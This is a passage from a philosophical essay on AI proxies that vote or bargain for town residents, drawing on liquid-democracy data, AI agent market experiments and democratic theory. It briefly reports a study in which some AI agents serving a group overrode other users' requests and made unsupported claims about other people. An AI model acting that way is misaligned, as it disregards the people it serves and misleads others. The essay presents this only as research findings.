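The largest trial took place in the German Pirate Party, which began using the LiquidFeedback platform in 2010 to survey its members' opinions. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed the platform's records up to November 2013, which cover 13,836 users and 499,009 votes. Members could lend their vote to another member for all issues, one policy area or a single issue, and that member could lend it to someone else. Everyone's votes were public, so members could check how theirs had been used.

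Votes became highly concentrated. Most members held only their own, while 38 "super-voters" each received more than 100 delegations. Recipients stood out more for how active they were than for agreeing with the members who lent them votes. Before the delegation, lenders and recipients had voted the same way 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for random pairs. The 61 percent is close to the rate at which the Stanford students' agents matched the students' votes, though the questions were different. The median recipient had voted on 64 issues and the median user on only 8. So the recipients were closer to trustees, and Kling and colleagues conclude that they had great freedom to act independently.

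Super-voters did not fully use their power to change results, and they often voted with the majority. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) comments that a balanced distribution of power may still be desirable. Many party members seem to have been concerned about the imbalance too. After a party congress in 2011, they argued about whether super-voters made the system undemocratic, and many stopped using it.

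The right to take back a vote could not have settled that argument, because only the member who lent the vote can use it. A member who had never lent a vote to a super-voter had nothing to withdraw, but could still be outvoted by 100 borrowed votes. Residents who refuse a proxy would be in the same position. Ana can dismiss her own proxy, but that does not help a neighbour who objects to how 700 other proxies vote.

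Lending votes also affected approval rates. Members who voted in person became more sceptical with practice, approving about 80 percent of proposals at first and later fewer than 50 percent. Their approval rate stayed at around 70 percent when the researchers included the votes that recipients cast for them. Kling and colleagues call this a stabilizing effect. It may also mean that some members' votes went to proposals they would have rejected if they had kept voting themselves.

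### What happens when some proxies are better than others?

AI proxies avoid one problem of liquid democracy because each resident can have her own proxy. But the proxies may differ in ability, which matters most under option (e), where they bargain.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company set up in December 2025, in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 of its employees. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in an office chat system without consulting them again. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later handed over the actual goods.

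Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

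The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. These people could compare their results from all four markets, which nobody could do in real life. The participants were volunteers from one company, and both models are now old. The sums were also small, so the survey might have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

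The disadvantage would be even harder to see in Ana's town. She can look up the price of a bike, but nobody knows how many playing-field votes a library roof is worth. If her proxy gives up three votes for the roof when a better proxy would have given up two, she will still receive a report that it secured her roof.

Better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. Anthropic found that people who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices. In the budget discussions studied by Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, less cooperative agents did gain influence. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Swap* (2026), supports the bargaining result. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and let an agent trade for them. When Anthropic reran the markets dozens of times,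 changing the model affected the negotiations more than changing the instructions did.

The book rankings also show the limits of a short interview. Each participant ranked ten books, which gives 45 pairs, and the agents ordered 61 percent of pairs as their principals did. The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they did not know enough about the people they represented. In such a case, Ana could improve her results by telling her proxy more, which takes time but costs less than buying a better model.

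Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions designed to distribute resources fairly. A town could also give every resident the same model, which would remove one source of inequality but give more influence to the model's maker.

Equal proxies can also serve a group badly. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated users who shared things such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. If Ana reviewed only her own proxy's actions, she might never learn that another resident's proxy had misrepresented her. A designated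 leader and clear priorities helped the agents share a budget, but a town would then have to decide who appoints the leader.

### How much will people tell their proxies?

Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse mathematically how much two people would tell their proxies. Each person wants the decision to be some number θ. The AI starts with a prior, μ, which is its idea of what people in general want. The person chooses how much to reveal, from α = 0 (nothing) to α = 1 (everything), and the proxy then asks, on average, for

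λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ.

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more, but each further detail adds less. The decision, D, is the average of what the two proxies ask for. Each person tries to minimize

L = (θ − D)² + c(α),

the squared distance between the decision and what they want, plus the cost c of explaining themselves. That cost rises more and more steeply, and a full explanation would be infinitely costly, so nobody gives one.

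The paper proves that people whose wishes are close enough to the prior reveal nothing. For everyone else, how much they reveal depends on what the other person wants. Suppose Ana and her neighbour Ben are deciding how many thousand dollars to spend on the playing field, and the prior is 50. Ana wants 80 and Ben wants 60. If Ana explains herself well enough to make λ = 0.8, her proxy asks for 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74. Ben says nothing, so his proxy asks for 50. The decision is the average, 62, which is close to what Ben wanted, so he benefits from Ana's effort without making any himself.

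Now suppose Ben wants 20. Ana's explanation moves the decision from 50 to 62, further from what he wants, so he has a stronger reason to explain himself too. If he also reaches λ = 0.8, his proxy asks for 26 and the decision returns to 50, where it would have been if neither of them had said anything. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, people on opposite sides of the prior compete to reveal more, while people on the same side tend to rely on each other.

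The game assumes that both people already have proxies, but the paper also compares the result with taking part in person, which suggests when people would have reason to use a proxy. If Ana and Ben, who want 80 and 60, attend themselves, they settle on the average, 70. Each is 10 away from what they wanted, so their squared losses total 100 + 100 = 200. No other decision gives a lower total, because the average of two numbers minimizes the sum of squared distances from them. With proxies, the decision is 62 and the losses total 324 + 4 = 328. Ben still does better with proxies, since his loss falls from 100 to 4. The pair also do better overall if the effort of attending, measured in the same units as the losses, exceeds the effort of Ana's explanation by more than 128. So proxies look most attractive when meetings take a lot of effort, when the AI is very capable, or when people already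 want roughly what it assumes they want.

One assumption of the model is that a proxy becomes more faithful as it learns more. On Habermolt, longer memories did not make proxies' opinions more distinctive, but interviews on the topic may have. Ana's proxy might therefore represent her better if she answered three questions about street lighting than if she gave it ten years of emails.

### Who answers for a lean that many proxies share?

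In the game-theoretic model, the prior stands in for the views of anyone who stays silent. Real AI models also have defaults. According to KIberblick, the agent in the trial chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs when it had no assigned lean. One analyst can defensibly follow such a default, but if thousands do, it can determine what a whole profession concludes. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of a "false consensus" among teams that use the same model.

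The same could happen to the street-lighting contract. Suppose 400 residents have firm views and split evenly, while the other 600 have none. If the 600 have proxies that all run on one model that favours the contract nine times in ten, the proxies add 540 votes in favour and 60 against. The contract passes 740 to 260. The council would think the town was enthusiastic, though the residents who had considered the question were evenly divided. Each of the 600 could read her proxy's reasons and find nothing to correct, because supporting the contract is a reasonable position and the model's lean is visible only when someone compares many votes.

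It would therefore be unfair to hold Ana wholly responsible. She chose to have a proxy, and the law may treat its votes as hers, but she cannot correct a pattern she has no way to see. Competition won't do much to correct it either, since customers with no complaint have no reason to leave. The developer may not have intended the lean, which can arise by accident in training. But the developer earns money from the proxies, and it can test the model across many principals and retrain it. It therefore seems reasonable to make the developer answerable first, at least to the extent of explaining the lean to the public. The developer could publish how its model would vote on each item if it knew nothing about the voter.

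A model's default can be counted as a vote without the voter marking a ballot. This weakens the objection that newspapers also influence thousands of votes, yet nobody makes their publishers answer for election results. Newspaper readers usually know the paper's politics and still have to mark their own ballots.

The town is responsible too, because it decides which ballots to accept. It could require proxies to leave an item blank when their principals have no view. In the example, the vote would then be tied at 200, and the council would know it had to persuade somebody. Only the town could act if models from several developers leaned the same way. The Habermolt results suggest this could happen, since the agents that users ran themselves wrote opinions as similar as those of the other agents.

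To find such leans, the town could ask every resident with a proxy to vote on two of the ten items, picked at random, before seeing how the proxy would vote. If all 1,000 residents had proxies, each item would get about 200 independent answers, enough to estimate the town's view to within about 7 percentage points and to detect a gap as large as the one on the lighting contract. The checks would also help Ana. If her proxy were wrong about three of the ten items, she would have a 53 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors. Since so few people on Habermolt corrected anything when it was optional, the town might have to require the two answers from anyone who wants to keep a proxy.

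## If a proxy always voted as its principal would have, would anything be lost?

Suppose the town has run such checks for ten years, Ana's proxy has never cast a vote she would not have cast, and nobody has secretly biased the model. Most of the objections to proxies so far would then disappear. No errors would add up across the town, and Ana would have no bad votes to find. Her choice of company for a predicting proxy wouldn't matter either, since two perfect ones would vote alike.

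Three different proxies could have this record. Under option (b), the votes match because Ana told the proxy how to cast them. Under (c), they match because it predicted her correctly, and under (d), because what it judged good for her happened to be what she wanted. The ballots and the budget are the same in all three cases, so anyone who thinks one of the three is better for self-government must care about something else. That something depends on why democracy matters, which philosophers have explained in at least four ways.

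### When only the results count

Instrumentalists value democracy for its results. As Lechterman describes their view, democracies are more reliable than other systems at respecting human rights, settling conflicts peacefully, creating prosperity, limiting inequality and giving people what they want. If three proxies produce the same budget, an instrumentalist has no reason to prefer one of them, or to prefer that Ana vote in person. She loses nothing and gets her evening back. (An instrumentalist could still count what voting does for the voter, as John Stuart Mill did.)

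But instrumentalists are unreliable supporters of a faithful proxy, because they don't value fidelity for its own sake. The political theorist Anna Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, imagines Peruvian factories whose pollution blows into Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together on emissions, and nearly all the Peruvians put their own industry first, the pollution would continue. Stilz suggests that an international commission that heard from everyone affected might strike a fairer balance, even without giving any of them a vote.

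Perfect proxies would not help the Bolivians, since the proxies would vote exactly as the Peruvians would. An instrumentalist would rather have proxies that voted better than their principals. In Ana's town, an instrumentalist would choose option (d) whenever the proxy's judgment is good, since (b) and (c) would repeat Ana's mistakes.

Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, gives a historical reason to doubt that only results count. From the late nineteenth century, reformers pressed the colonial powers to give up forced labour and other abuses, without questioning colonial rule itself. After 1919, a League of Nations commission required annual reports from the powers ruling its mandated territories, and it publicized abuses. If one of these reformed colonies had met every standard of decent government, an instrumentalist, who holds that only results count, would have had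 no grounds to object to it. Most people think that its inhabitants would have. Stilz acknowledges that an instrumentalist can reply that benevolent colonialism would not be wrong.

### Standing above and below one another

Other philosophers value democracy because it lets people live as equals. In *Rule Over None II*, Niko Kolodny (2014) first rejects several popular defences of democracy, including the claims that it gives people what they want and that it makes them self-governing. He defends it as part of social equality, in which nobody stands above or below anybody else. Lovett and Zuehl compare the political hierarchy he objects to with hereditary caste.

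On this view, correspondence isn't enough. Suppose one family has always set a town's budget, and its tastes match the residents' so exactly that nobody has ever wanted a different budget. The residents get the budget they want, but they are still the family's inferiors in power because the family alone decides.

If each resident has one vote and an equally good proxy, however, no resident has more power over the budget than another. Ana does not become her neighbours' inferior by leaving the voting to software while they vote in person. As Lovett and Zuehl point out, people who worry about hierarchy usually care about who has the opportunity to influence decisions, and a person who votes doesn't become the superior of one who stays at home. The software is not Ana's superior either. Lechterman notes that even an AI ruler would not live among us as a member of society and collect social privileges,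 and a program that casts a single vote has far less power than a ruler.

By assumption, the company behind the software never tampers with a vote, but it may still be able to. If a routine update could change 900 ballots, the company's owners are in the same position as the old family, even if they never use that power. Equality therefore requires that no person or firm be able to change the proxies alone. The town could, for instance, insist on approving every update.

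Option (d) raises a further problem, paternalism. Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that objections to paternalism also rest on claims against inferiority. Someone who overrules Ana for her own good ranks their judgment about her life above hers. Her trustee has agreed with her for ten years, so nobody has overruled her yet, but whoever wrote its definition of her good could. The objection is much weaker if she chose the trustee herself and can overrule it.

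Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, questions whether Kolodny has made a decisive case for representative democracy, and suggests that egalitarians should be open to other ways of reducing the threat of hierarchy. Equal proxies under public control could be one of them. *Democracy and Social Equality* goes further, arguing that unequal political power does not necessarily involve social inequality. If so, even unequal proxies need not make anyone socially inferior.

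Lovett and Zuehl have the opposite complaint, that equality leaves out part of what makes democracy valuable. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. A society that replaced its legislature with this algorithm would have no political hierarchy, because everyone would be equally powerless, but they think it would still have lost something. Kolodny accepts a similar consequence for old constitutions, whose writers are dead and so cannot be anyone's superiors. He thinks government by the "dead hand of the past" is a problem, if at all, only because of its effects. A proxy that votes on the basis of Ana's past choices is a small case of the same thing, except that the past choices are her own.

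### Would the vote change if Ana changed her mind?

The philosopher Philip Pettit is a leading defender of republicanism, the view that people are free only if nobody can interfere with them at will. On this view, a servant with an indulgent master is unfree even if the master never gives an order. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) connects the idea with republican Rome, the Italian city republics, Holland and England, and the leaders of the eighteenth-century American, French and Irish revolutions. He is answering Kolodny, who would replace the ideal of non-domination with one of non-subordination, or "having no other individual as master".

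A state has the power to interfere with its citizens, so it could easily become such a master. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that democratic institutions prevent this by giving citizens control over the state. Control requires more than influence. If a crowd outside the town hall makes so much noise that the council postpones the budget, the crowd has influenced the budget without directing it.

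This explains what is wrong with the trustee in (d), even after ten perfect years. Ana wanted the library roof, and the trustee judged the roof good for her. If she had turned against the roof, the trustee would still have judged it good for her and voted for it, so her ballot matched her wishes without depending on them. Even a broken proxy that always votes yes has a perfect record in a year when Ana favours all ten items. Whether she controls her ballot depends on what would have happened if she had wanted something else, and a list of matching votes doesn't show that.

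Lovett and Zuehl describe a similar case in which a country's voters choose a right-wing party, but if the Communists had won, a foreign power would have overthrown them and installed the right-wing party anyway. The people have the government they chose, but Lovett and Zuehl think they are less fully its authors because they could not have had the other one. A proxy company that would secretly reverse any vote against its own street-lighting contract is like the foreign power. As long as Ana favours the contract, the company never has to intervene, and her proxy always votes as she would.

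A predicting proxy does better than a trustee because its votes track its principal's opinions, but those opinions may not cause the votes. Suppose the proxy has read an article about children with nowhere to play. It correctly predicts that Ana will read the article at eight in the morning and be persuaded to support the playing field, so it casts her vote for the field at seven. Her opinion can't have caused the vote, because she formed it an hour later. The article led to both the vote and the opinion.

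Ana's thinking about the newspaper article contributed nothing to her vote. A different article would have changed both her opinion and her vote, so in a sense the vote would have changed if her mind had, but only because both depended on the article. A barometer and a storm are related in the same way. The needle falls before the rain starts because both depend on the air pressure, not because the storm moves the needle.

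This is easy to fix if the proxy shows Ana a draft at seven and lets her change it until the town counts the votes at noon. If the proxy is perfect, she will never change anything, but she will still control her ballot. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal controls the car's speed in the same way, even in a lesson when she never presses it. If Ana has this control, Pettit's account seems to allow (c), provided that nobody else has the same power over her ballot.

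### Makers and takers

A fourth group of philosophers values democracy because it lets people shape their common life themselves. Stilz calls people "takers" when they benefit from their institutions and "makers" when they create and sustain them together. The inhabitants of a well-run colony might have benefited from its institutions, but they were not makers in this sense.

For Stilz, citizens can be makers without deciding every law. They sustain a state by obeying its laws, paying taxes, voting and cooperating with officials, and they do these things as parts of a shared activity. This expresses their will as long as the state protects basic rights, including the ability to form and express political opinions, and citizens by and large actually affirm their cooperation. The right to vote does not guarantee that affirmation. Ireland elected members of the British parliament from 1801 until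 its independence in 1922, and France gave all adults in Algeria the vote in the 1950s, but the Irish and the Algerians remained alienated from the states that ruled them.

A town could meet both conditions with any of the three proxies, even the trustee, if its residents regarded the system as something they ran together. But they have to affirm it themselves. According to *Unwanted Compatriots* (2021), Stilz's later book *Territorial Sovereignty* bases legitimate authority on the actual, not hypothetical, consent of the governed. So even a perfect forecast that 900 of the 1,000 residents would approve of the system does not count as their approval. The paper criticizes Stilz as inconsistent about how much it matters when people don't want to share a political community with a particular group. A proxy system could raise a similar difficulty if it treated everyone fairly but 100 residents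 still felt alienated by it.

Lovett and Zuehl set a stricter standard because they are concerned with authorship of particular decisions. In their view, people jointly author a decision when it expresses an intention they share. Each person must aim for the group to bring about the result and have a plan for their own part in it. The plans must be compatible, and most people must be ready to do their part if they think enough others will do theirs. If 600 residents want a new library roof and each tells a proxy to vote for it, counting on the others to do the same, the decision to build it expresses their joint intention, even though software delivered the ballots.

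Under (c), authorship depends on what the residents have already thought about. Suppose that 600 residents would support the roof if they knew of the plan, but only 250 of them have ever considered it and the other 350 have never heard of it. The proxies correctly predict how everyone would vote, and the roof passes by 600 votes to 400. It would have failed without the votes cast for the 350, but only the 250 can claim to be its joint authors, because the 350 had no intention that it could express.

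Lovett and Zuehl make the same objection to legislatures chosen by lot, such as those Guerrero defends. They insist on an actual causal link between what people want and what the government does. Supporters might reply that most people would have voted the same way in the chamber, but Lovett and Zuehl call such hypothetical connections "immaterial."

A predicting proxy can therefore do two different things. It can work out from Ana's emails that she has already decided to support the roof, and vote accordingly. It can also work out what she would think about street lighting if she ever considered it, and vote on that basis. It may be equally accurate in both cases, but only the first vote carries out a decision she has made.

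How much Ana loses when a proxy forecasts her vote depends on how she would have decided that vote herself. *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, by Lovett, discusses a view widely held among political scientists, that citizens know little about politics, bend the evidence to favour their own side and let political elites determine their opinions. Lovett argues that these failings matter because they make citizens less autonomous. A concern for equality can't fully explain why they are bad, and it would not help if everyone were equally ignorant. If Ana would have voted on the lighting contract by guessing, her own vote would have given her little authorship, so she loses little when a proxy forecasts her guess.

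### Is a perfect forecast of a vote already a vote?

A more general argument is that people report their preferences in a survey but make a decision when they vote. Ana may have no view about the playing field until she weighs it against her taxes, and she settles the matter for herself by marking her ballot. Predicting her decision is not the same as making it, so however accurate the proxy is, its forecast is only evidence about a vote she has not cast.

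A perfectly predicted jury verdict seems to support the argument. Suppose twelve jurors have heard the evidence, and a machine that has never been wrong predicts they will convict. The judge sends the jurors home before they discuss the case, and sentences the defendant. He would have gone to prison anyway, but he can fairly complain that no jury has found him guilty, because the jurors never made the judgments the machine predicted.

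The complaint is weaker if the prediction comes later. Suppose the jurors have finished arguing and each has reached a conclusion, and the machine announces the verdict as they walk back to the courtroom. It has only reported their decision early. Much less is lost in this case, though a juror can still change her mind until the court records the verdict. Ana's votes on the roof and the lighting contract differ in the same way, since she has made up her mind about one and never considered the other.

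Promises lead to a slightly different conclusion. Suppose Ana knows that her neighbour Ben would promise to lend her his car on Saturday if she asked, but she doesn't ask. If Ben lends the car to somebody else, he has broken no promise, even though her prediction was correct. A promise changes what people owe each other only if someone actually makes it. Votes work in a similar way. Residents have to pay for the roof because a majority voted for it, and the council could not tax them on the ground that a majority would have done so.

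But Ben can let somebody else promise on his behalf. If he tells his assistant to promise whatever he would have promised, and she correctly judges that he would lend Ana the car, her promise binds him. The obligation comes from his authorization together with her prediction, not from the prediction alone. No court, however, would accept a verdict from a juror's representative, however faithful, because the defendant has a right to the juror's own judgment.

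So it matters whether a vote is more like a promise or a verdict. A ballot on street lighting seems closer to a promise, since the residents are mainly committing their own money. A ballot on closing the school is more like a verdict. The families who would lose the school can expect their neighbours to have considered their case, and correctly forecasting the neighbours' conclusion does not meet that expectation. Anyone who thinks every vote is like a verdict will be drawn to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's claim that nobody can represent another person's will.

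### What Ana has already decided

Defenders of proxies can reply that Ana did make a decision when she chose to use the proxy. Lovett and Zuehl consider a small society in which elders make the important decisions but would lose their position if the community stopped supporting them. The members of this society are authors of being ruled by the elders, but not of what the elders do. Similarly, under (d) Ana is the author of having a trustee, but not of its votes. The comparison counts less against (c), because the elders follow their own judgment, whereas a perfect predictor follows the judgment Ana would have reached.

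A standing instruction is also a decision, and it may be better than a hurried vote. Suppose Ana tells her proxy to oppose anything that would raise her taxes by more than $50 a year. If the playing field would raise them by $80, the proxy carries out her decision by voting against it. She can defend the vote, and a neighbour can try to talk her out of the rule behind it.

An instruction to "vote as I would" is different because it settles nothing about playing fields or taxes. If the neighbour asks the principal why she opposed the field, she can only say that she would have voted against it herself. Many instructions fall in between. "Put children first" probably settles the playing field, but the proxy would still have to predict her vote on the lighting.

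Worrying about control over one vote among so many can also seem strange. If each of the other 999 residents were equally likely to vote yes or no, Ana's vote would decide an item about 2.5 percent of the time. If each had a 60 percent chance of voting yes, her vote would decide fewer than one item in 20 billion. In a country of 300 million people, her chance of deciding an item would usually be even smaller.

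Lovett and Zuehl answer that a person's authorship depends on how much the shared intention contributes to the result, and does not shrink in proportion to that person's individual influence. An intention that millions of people share can change national policy. Each person needs some influence, just as each atom in a thrown brick helps break the window, but it can be extremely small.

A defender of (c) can ask why, if a tiny contribution is enough, the past choices from which the proxy learned about Ana are not. Presumably the reason is that a contribution has to come through an intention about the matter at hand. Ana's vote on last year's road repairs may have helped to cause her proxy's vote on the lighting contract, but she did not cast it for that purpose. Lovett and Zuehl say that people might not express their intentions if a third party constantly arranged the world to fulfil them,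 but they admit that the right kind of causal connection is difficult to define.

The fact that each vote matters little is also a poor defence of using a proxy when everyone uses one. If only Ana lets a proxy forecast her vote on the lighting contract, the other 999 residents still decide. But if all 1,000 do so and none of them has thought about lighting, the town signs a contract that nobody chose.

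That may be acceptable for street lighting. Lovett and Zuehl allow that people can author a policy's general character without authoring its details. British citizens who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service may still share the intention that it exist. Ana could likewise decide the school question and the total budget herself, and leave the lighting to a forecast.

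More participation is not always better in other fields either. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He also wrote "Should We Automate Democracy?" in *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*.

### Which proxies each account accepts

The table applies the accounts to Ana's three proxies. The accounts were developed for elections and governments, so the conditions are inferences from them.

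| Account | (b) Instructed proxy | (c) Predicting proxy | (d) Proxy that judges her good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalism | Yes, if her instructions lead to good decisions | Yes, if the votes she would cast lead to good decisions | Yes, and preferable if it judges better than she does |
| Equality (Kolodny) | Yes, if all residents can have an equally good one and nobody can tamper with it | Yes, on the same condition | Only if she also chose it and can overrule it |
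| Popular control (Pettit) | Yes, if she can change her instructions until the count | Yes, if she can change the vote until the count and nobody else can | Only if she can overrule it before the count |
| Authorship of decisions (Lovett and Zuehl) | Yes, on items that her instructions settle | Only on items about which she has already formed an intention | No, though she is the author of having it |
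| Authorship of institutions (Stilz) | Yes, if the town protects basic rights and residents actually affirm the system | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

The accounts also differ in how much people would have to give up. Lechterman thinks it is unclear how much weight to give people's interest in seeing the social world as their own work, and he thinks many might trade it for a large reduction in injustice. Little injustice is at stake in most town budgets, so Ana has less reason to make that trade. A proxy that asked her about every item she had not considered, and let her change any vote before the count, would satisfy everyone in the table except the instrumentalists, who would object whenever she was wrong.

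## Must people take part in person?

Under the accounts in the table, Ana need not attend a meeting, and under most of them software could mark her ballot once she has decided how to vote. Two older arguments imply that she should do more. The first is that politics benefits the people who take part by making them better informed, more capable and less selfish. The second is that self-government includes taking part, so a town whose residents stay at home does not govern itself, even if staying at home does them no harm.

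The two arguments need different support. If taking part in politics matters because it trains people, researchers can measure whether the training works, and Ana might be able to get it elsewhere. If taking part is instead part of what self-government is, its effects on her don't matter to the argument and nothing can replace it. Similarly, playing a recording of Ana's voice in a choir would not count as her singing, even if the audience heard the same music.

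### Mill's good despot

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), imagines a good despot who sees all that happens in the country, picks honest officials, passes good laws and taxes people lightly. He argues that few people under such a ruler would think about public questions, since their thoughts could have no effect, and in time they would know and care little about them. Their sympathies would narrow too, because "the food of feeling is action" and they would have nothing to do for their country. Mill concludes that in a fairly advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, and gives the example of Augustus, whose mild rule, he says, prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

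A despot might try to avoid this by allowing a free press and open discussion. But public opinion would then form and sooner or later oppose him. If he gave way, he would no longer be a despot, and if he refused, he would have to silence his critics or fight a conflict that Mill thinks he would lose.

Mill's despot resembles an AI governor more than a personal proxy. Ana's thoughts about the playing field still have an effect under option (c), because she can correct the proxy's vote. But the proxy weakens the incentive Mill relies on. Having to vote herself would give Ana a reason to find out what the field costs, but with a proxy voting for her, she has that reason only when she suspects it is wrong.

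That incentive is already weak, since her single vote seldom decides an item. Mill also took his best examples of political education from the Athenian assembly and popular courts, and from English juries and parish offices, rather than from the polling booth. In those settings, people have to weigh interests other than their own, settle conflicting claims by a rule other than personal preference, and work alongside more experienced people. Voting alone at home on ten items involves little of this. If Mill is right about how politics educates people, Ana's town would lose little if proxies cast solitary votes, but a good deal if they replaced the meeting.

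Mill also thought that in any community larger than a small town, people can take part personally in only very minor public business, so his ideal government is representative. Ana's town is small enough that he might have expected its residents to do more in person.

In *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970), Carole Pateman built on Mill and Rousseau to argue against political scientists who thought citizens need only choose between competing leaders, and who saw low participation as harmless or even useful. In her view, people acquire the skills and confidence that democracy needs by practising it, above all at work, where most adults spend their days following orders. She drew on surveys that linked having a say at work with feeling politically competent, and on workers' self-management in Yugoslavia. On this view, Ana could learn to govern by helping to run her workplace and leave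 the street lighting to a proxy, but a resident who takes part in no other decisions would lose more by using one.

Mansbridge's *Practice–Thought–Practice* describes a difficulty seen by Arnold Kaufman, the philosopher who coined the term "participatory democracy": people gain political ability by taking part, but those who have never taken part may lack the ability to make a democracy work. The same difficulty could make proxies hard to abandon. A town that used them for ten years and then wanted to stop might find that few residents still knew how to run a meeting or read a budget.

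Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* applies the educational argument to AI. The essay argues that AI representatives can collect people's preferences but can't form citizens. The Athenian assembly met about forty times a year, and most citizens served a year on a council chosen by lot. A few professional administrators could have decided faster, but the essay holds that the system's purpose was to produce citizens. It argues that no AI system could do this, because people become citizens by sharing responsibility for consequences with others who also have to live with them. But it accepts that software can make taking part easier, for instance by putting a planning document into plain language.

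Yet the essay also argues that modern democracies have largely stopped shaping people into citizens. If so, replacing today's elections with proxies would destroy little of value, but it might entrench a poor arrangement. The comparison with Athens is also limited, since only about 30,000 of its 250,000 to 300,000 residents were full citizens.

### Does taking part change people?

The idea that one civic activity leads to others is hard to test, because people who go to meetings usually cared about politics beforehand. Pateman wrote in 1989 that researchers might never settle the matter, and Mansbridge thought the effect likely but difficult to demonstrate. Gastil, Deess and colleagues, in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (2008), cite both and offer a way around the problem by studying jurors. Courts summon people whether or not they are interested in politics, and chance events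 decide which of them deliberate.

The researchers collected court records on 13,237 jurors from eight American counties and found voting histories for 8,614 of them. They compared jurors who had deliberated with those whose trials had ended early, for instance because the parties settled. Among people who had voted in fewer than half of past elections, those who reached a verdict in a criminal case later voted at a rate 4.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group. For members of hung juries, which could not agree on at least one charge, the difference was 6.8 points. Each additional charge a jury considered added 1.3 points. Hung juries had also deliberated longer, about nine hours on average compared with three and a half.

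An increase of 4.3 points means one extra vote in about 23 elections, and an increase of 6.8 points means one in about 15. A few hours' work therefore had a lasting but small effect. Gastil and colleagues found no significant effect on people who already voted often, or on jurors in civil cases. The result for verdicts was also statistically weak, since chance alone could produce such a result up to one time in ten. It does fit an earlier pilot study, which found an increase of 7.7 points.

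It is less certain that deliberation caused the change. Alternates, who hear the trial but don't join the discussion, showed no significant increase. But the estimated increase for them was 2.2 points, with a wide margin of error, so the data cannot clearly separate the effect of deliberating from that of sitting through a trial. In interviews with 12 other jurors, nine mentioned voting when they talked about jury service as a responsibility, so a sense of duty may carry over from jury service to voting.

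The main analysis left out people who had never voted, the group proxies would most often represent. It also measured jurors' turnout, which can rise without the better judgment and concern for others that Mill claimed public work produces.

*The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) comes closer to Mill's claim. It uses the random selection of members for an assembly run by the city of Lisbon. After two full days of structured discussion, members knew more about the issue and had more confidence that government responds to people like them. They did not become more confident in their own political abilities or better at recognizing how hard collective decisions are. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review of such assemblies, finds some lasting effects on participants but calls the evidence for most wider effects tentative or mixed.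 Knobloch and Gastil (2013), in *Participant Accounts of Political Transformation*, say that public participation can change people "under the right circumstances", which seems about right. Ana's ten-item ballot is a referendum, and researchers have studied the effects of referendums on voters much less than the effects of assemblies on their members.

Whether relying on AI weakens political judgment is a separate question, which researchers have so far argued about more than they have measured. Furlanis and Cerovac (2025), in *Human-AI Political Symbiosis*, start from Mill's view that a good government both improves its citizens' abilities and makes good use of the abilities they have. They worry that people will find AI summaries so convenient that they stop consulting other sources and become easier to manipulate. They propose closer cooperation with AI, designed to strengthen people's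 abilities, and doubt that education and regulation alone can keep pace.

The trial in which analysts adopted an AI agent's choices without noticing gives some reason for concern, but it measured the agent's influence during one task, not whether the analysts judged worse afterwards without it. A town could test that by giving proxies to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and, after a year, asking everyone to work through a new budget unaided. If Mill is right, the volunteers who had proxies should understand the budget less well.

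### Can anyone else will on Ana's behalf?

In *Deputies or Representatives*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau bases his case on what law is, rather than on what politics does for people's minds. He defines law as a declaration of the general will, the will of the people as a body directed at the common good. A will, he says, cannot have a representative, because "it is either the same, or other". If deputies want what the people want, the people's own will is what counts, and if they want something else, they are imposing it. He concludes that deputies can only be stewards, and that a law the people have not ratified in person is no law. In his view, the English are free only while they are electing a parliament, although they think they are free.

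Rousseau's rule is stricter than this reason justifies. If Ana has decided to support the library roof and tells a proxy to vote for it, the vote expresses her will, and the proxy is like a postal worker carrying her letter. Rousseau's reason does count against a trustee, who would decide for her how to vote.

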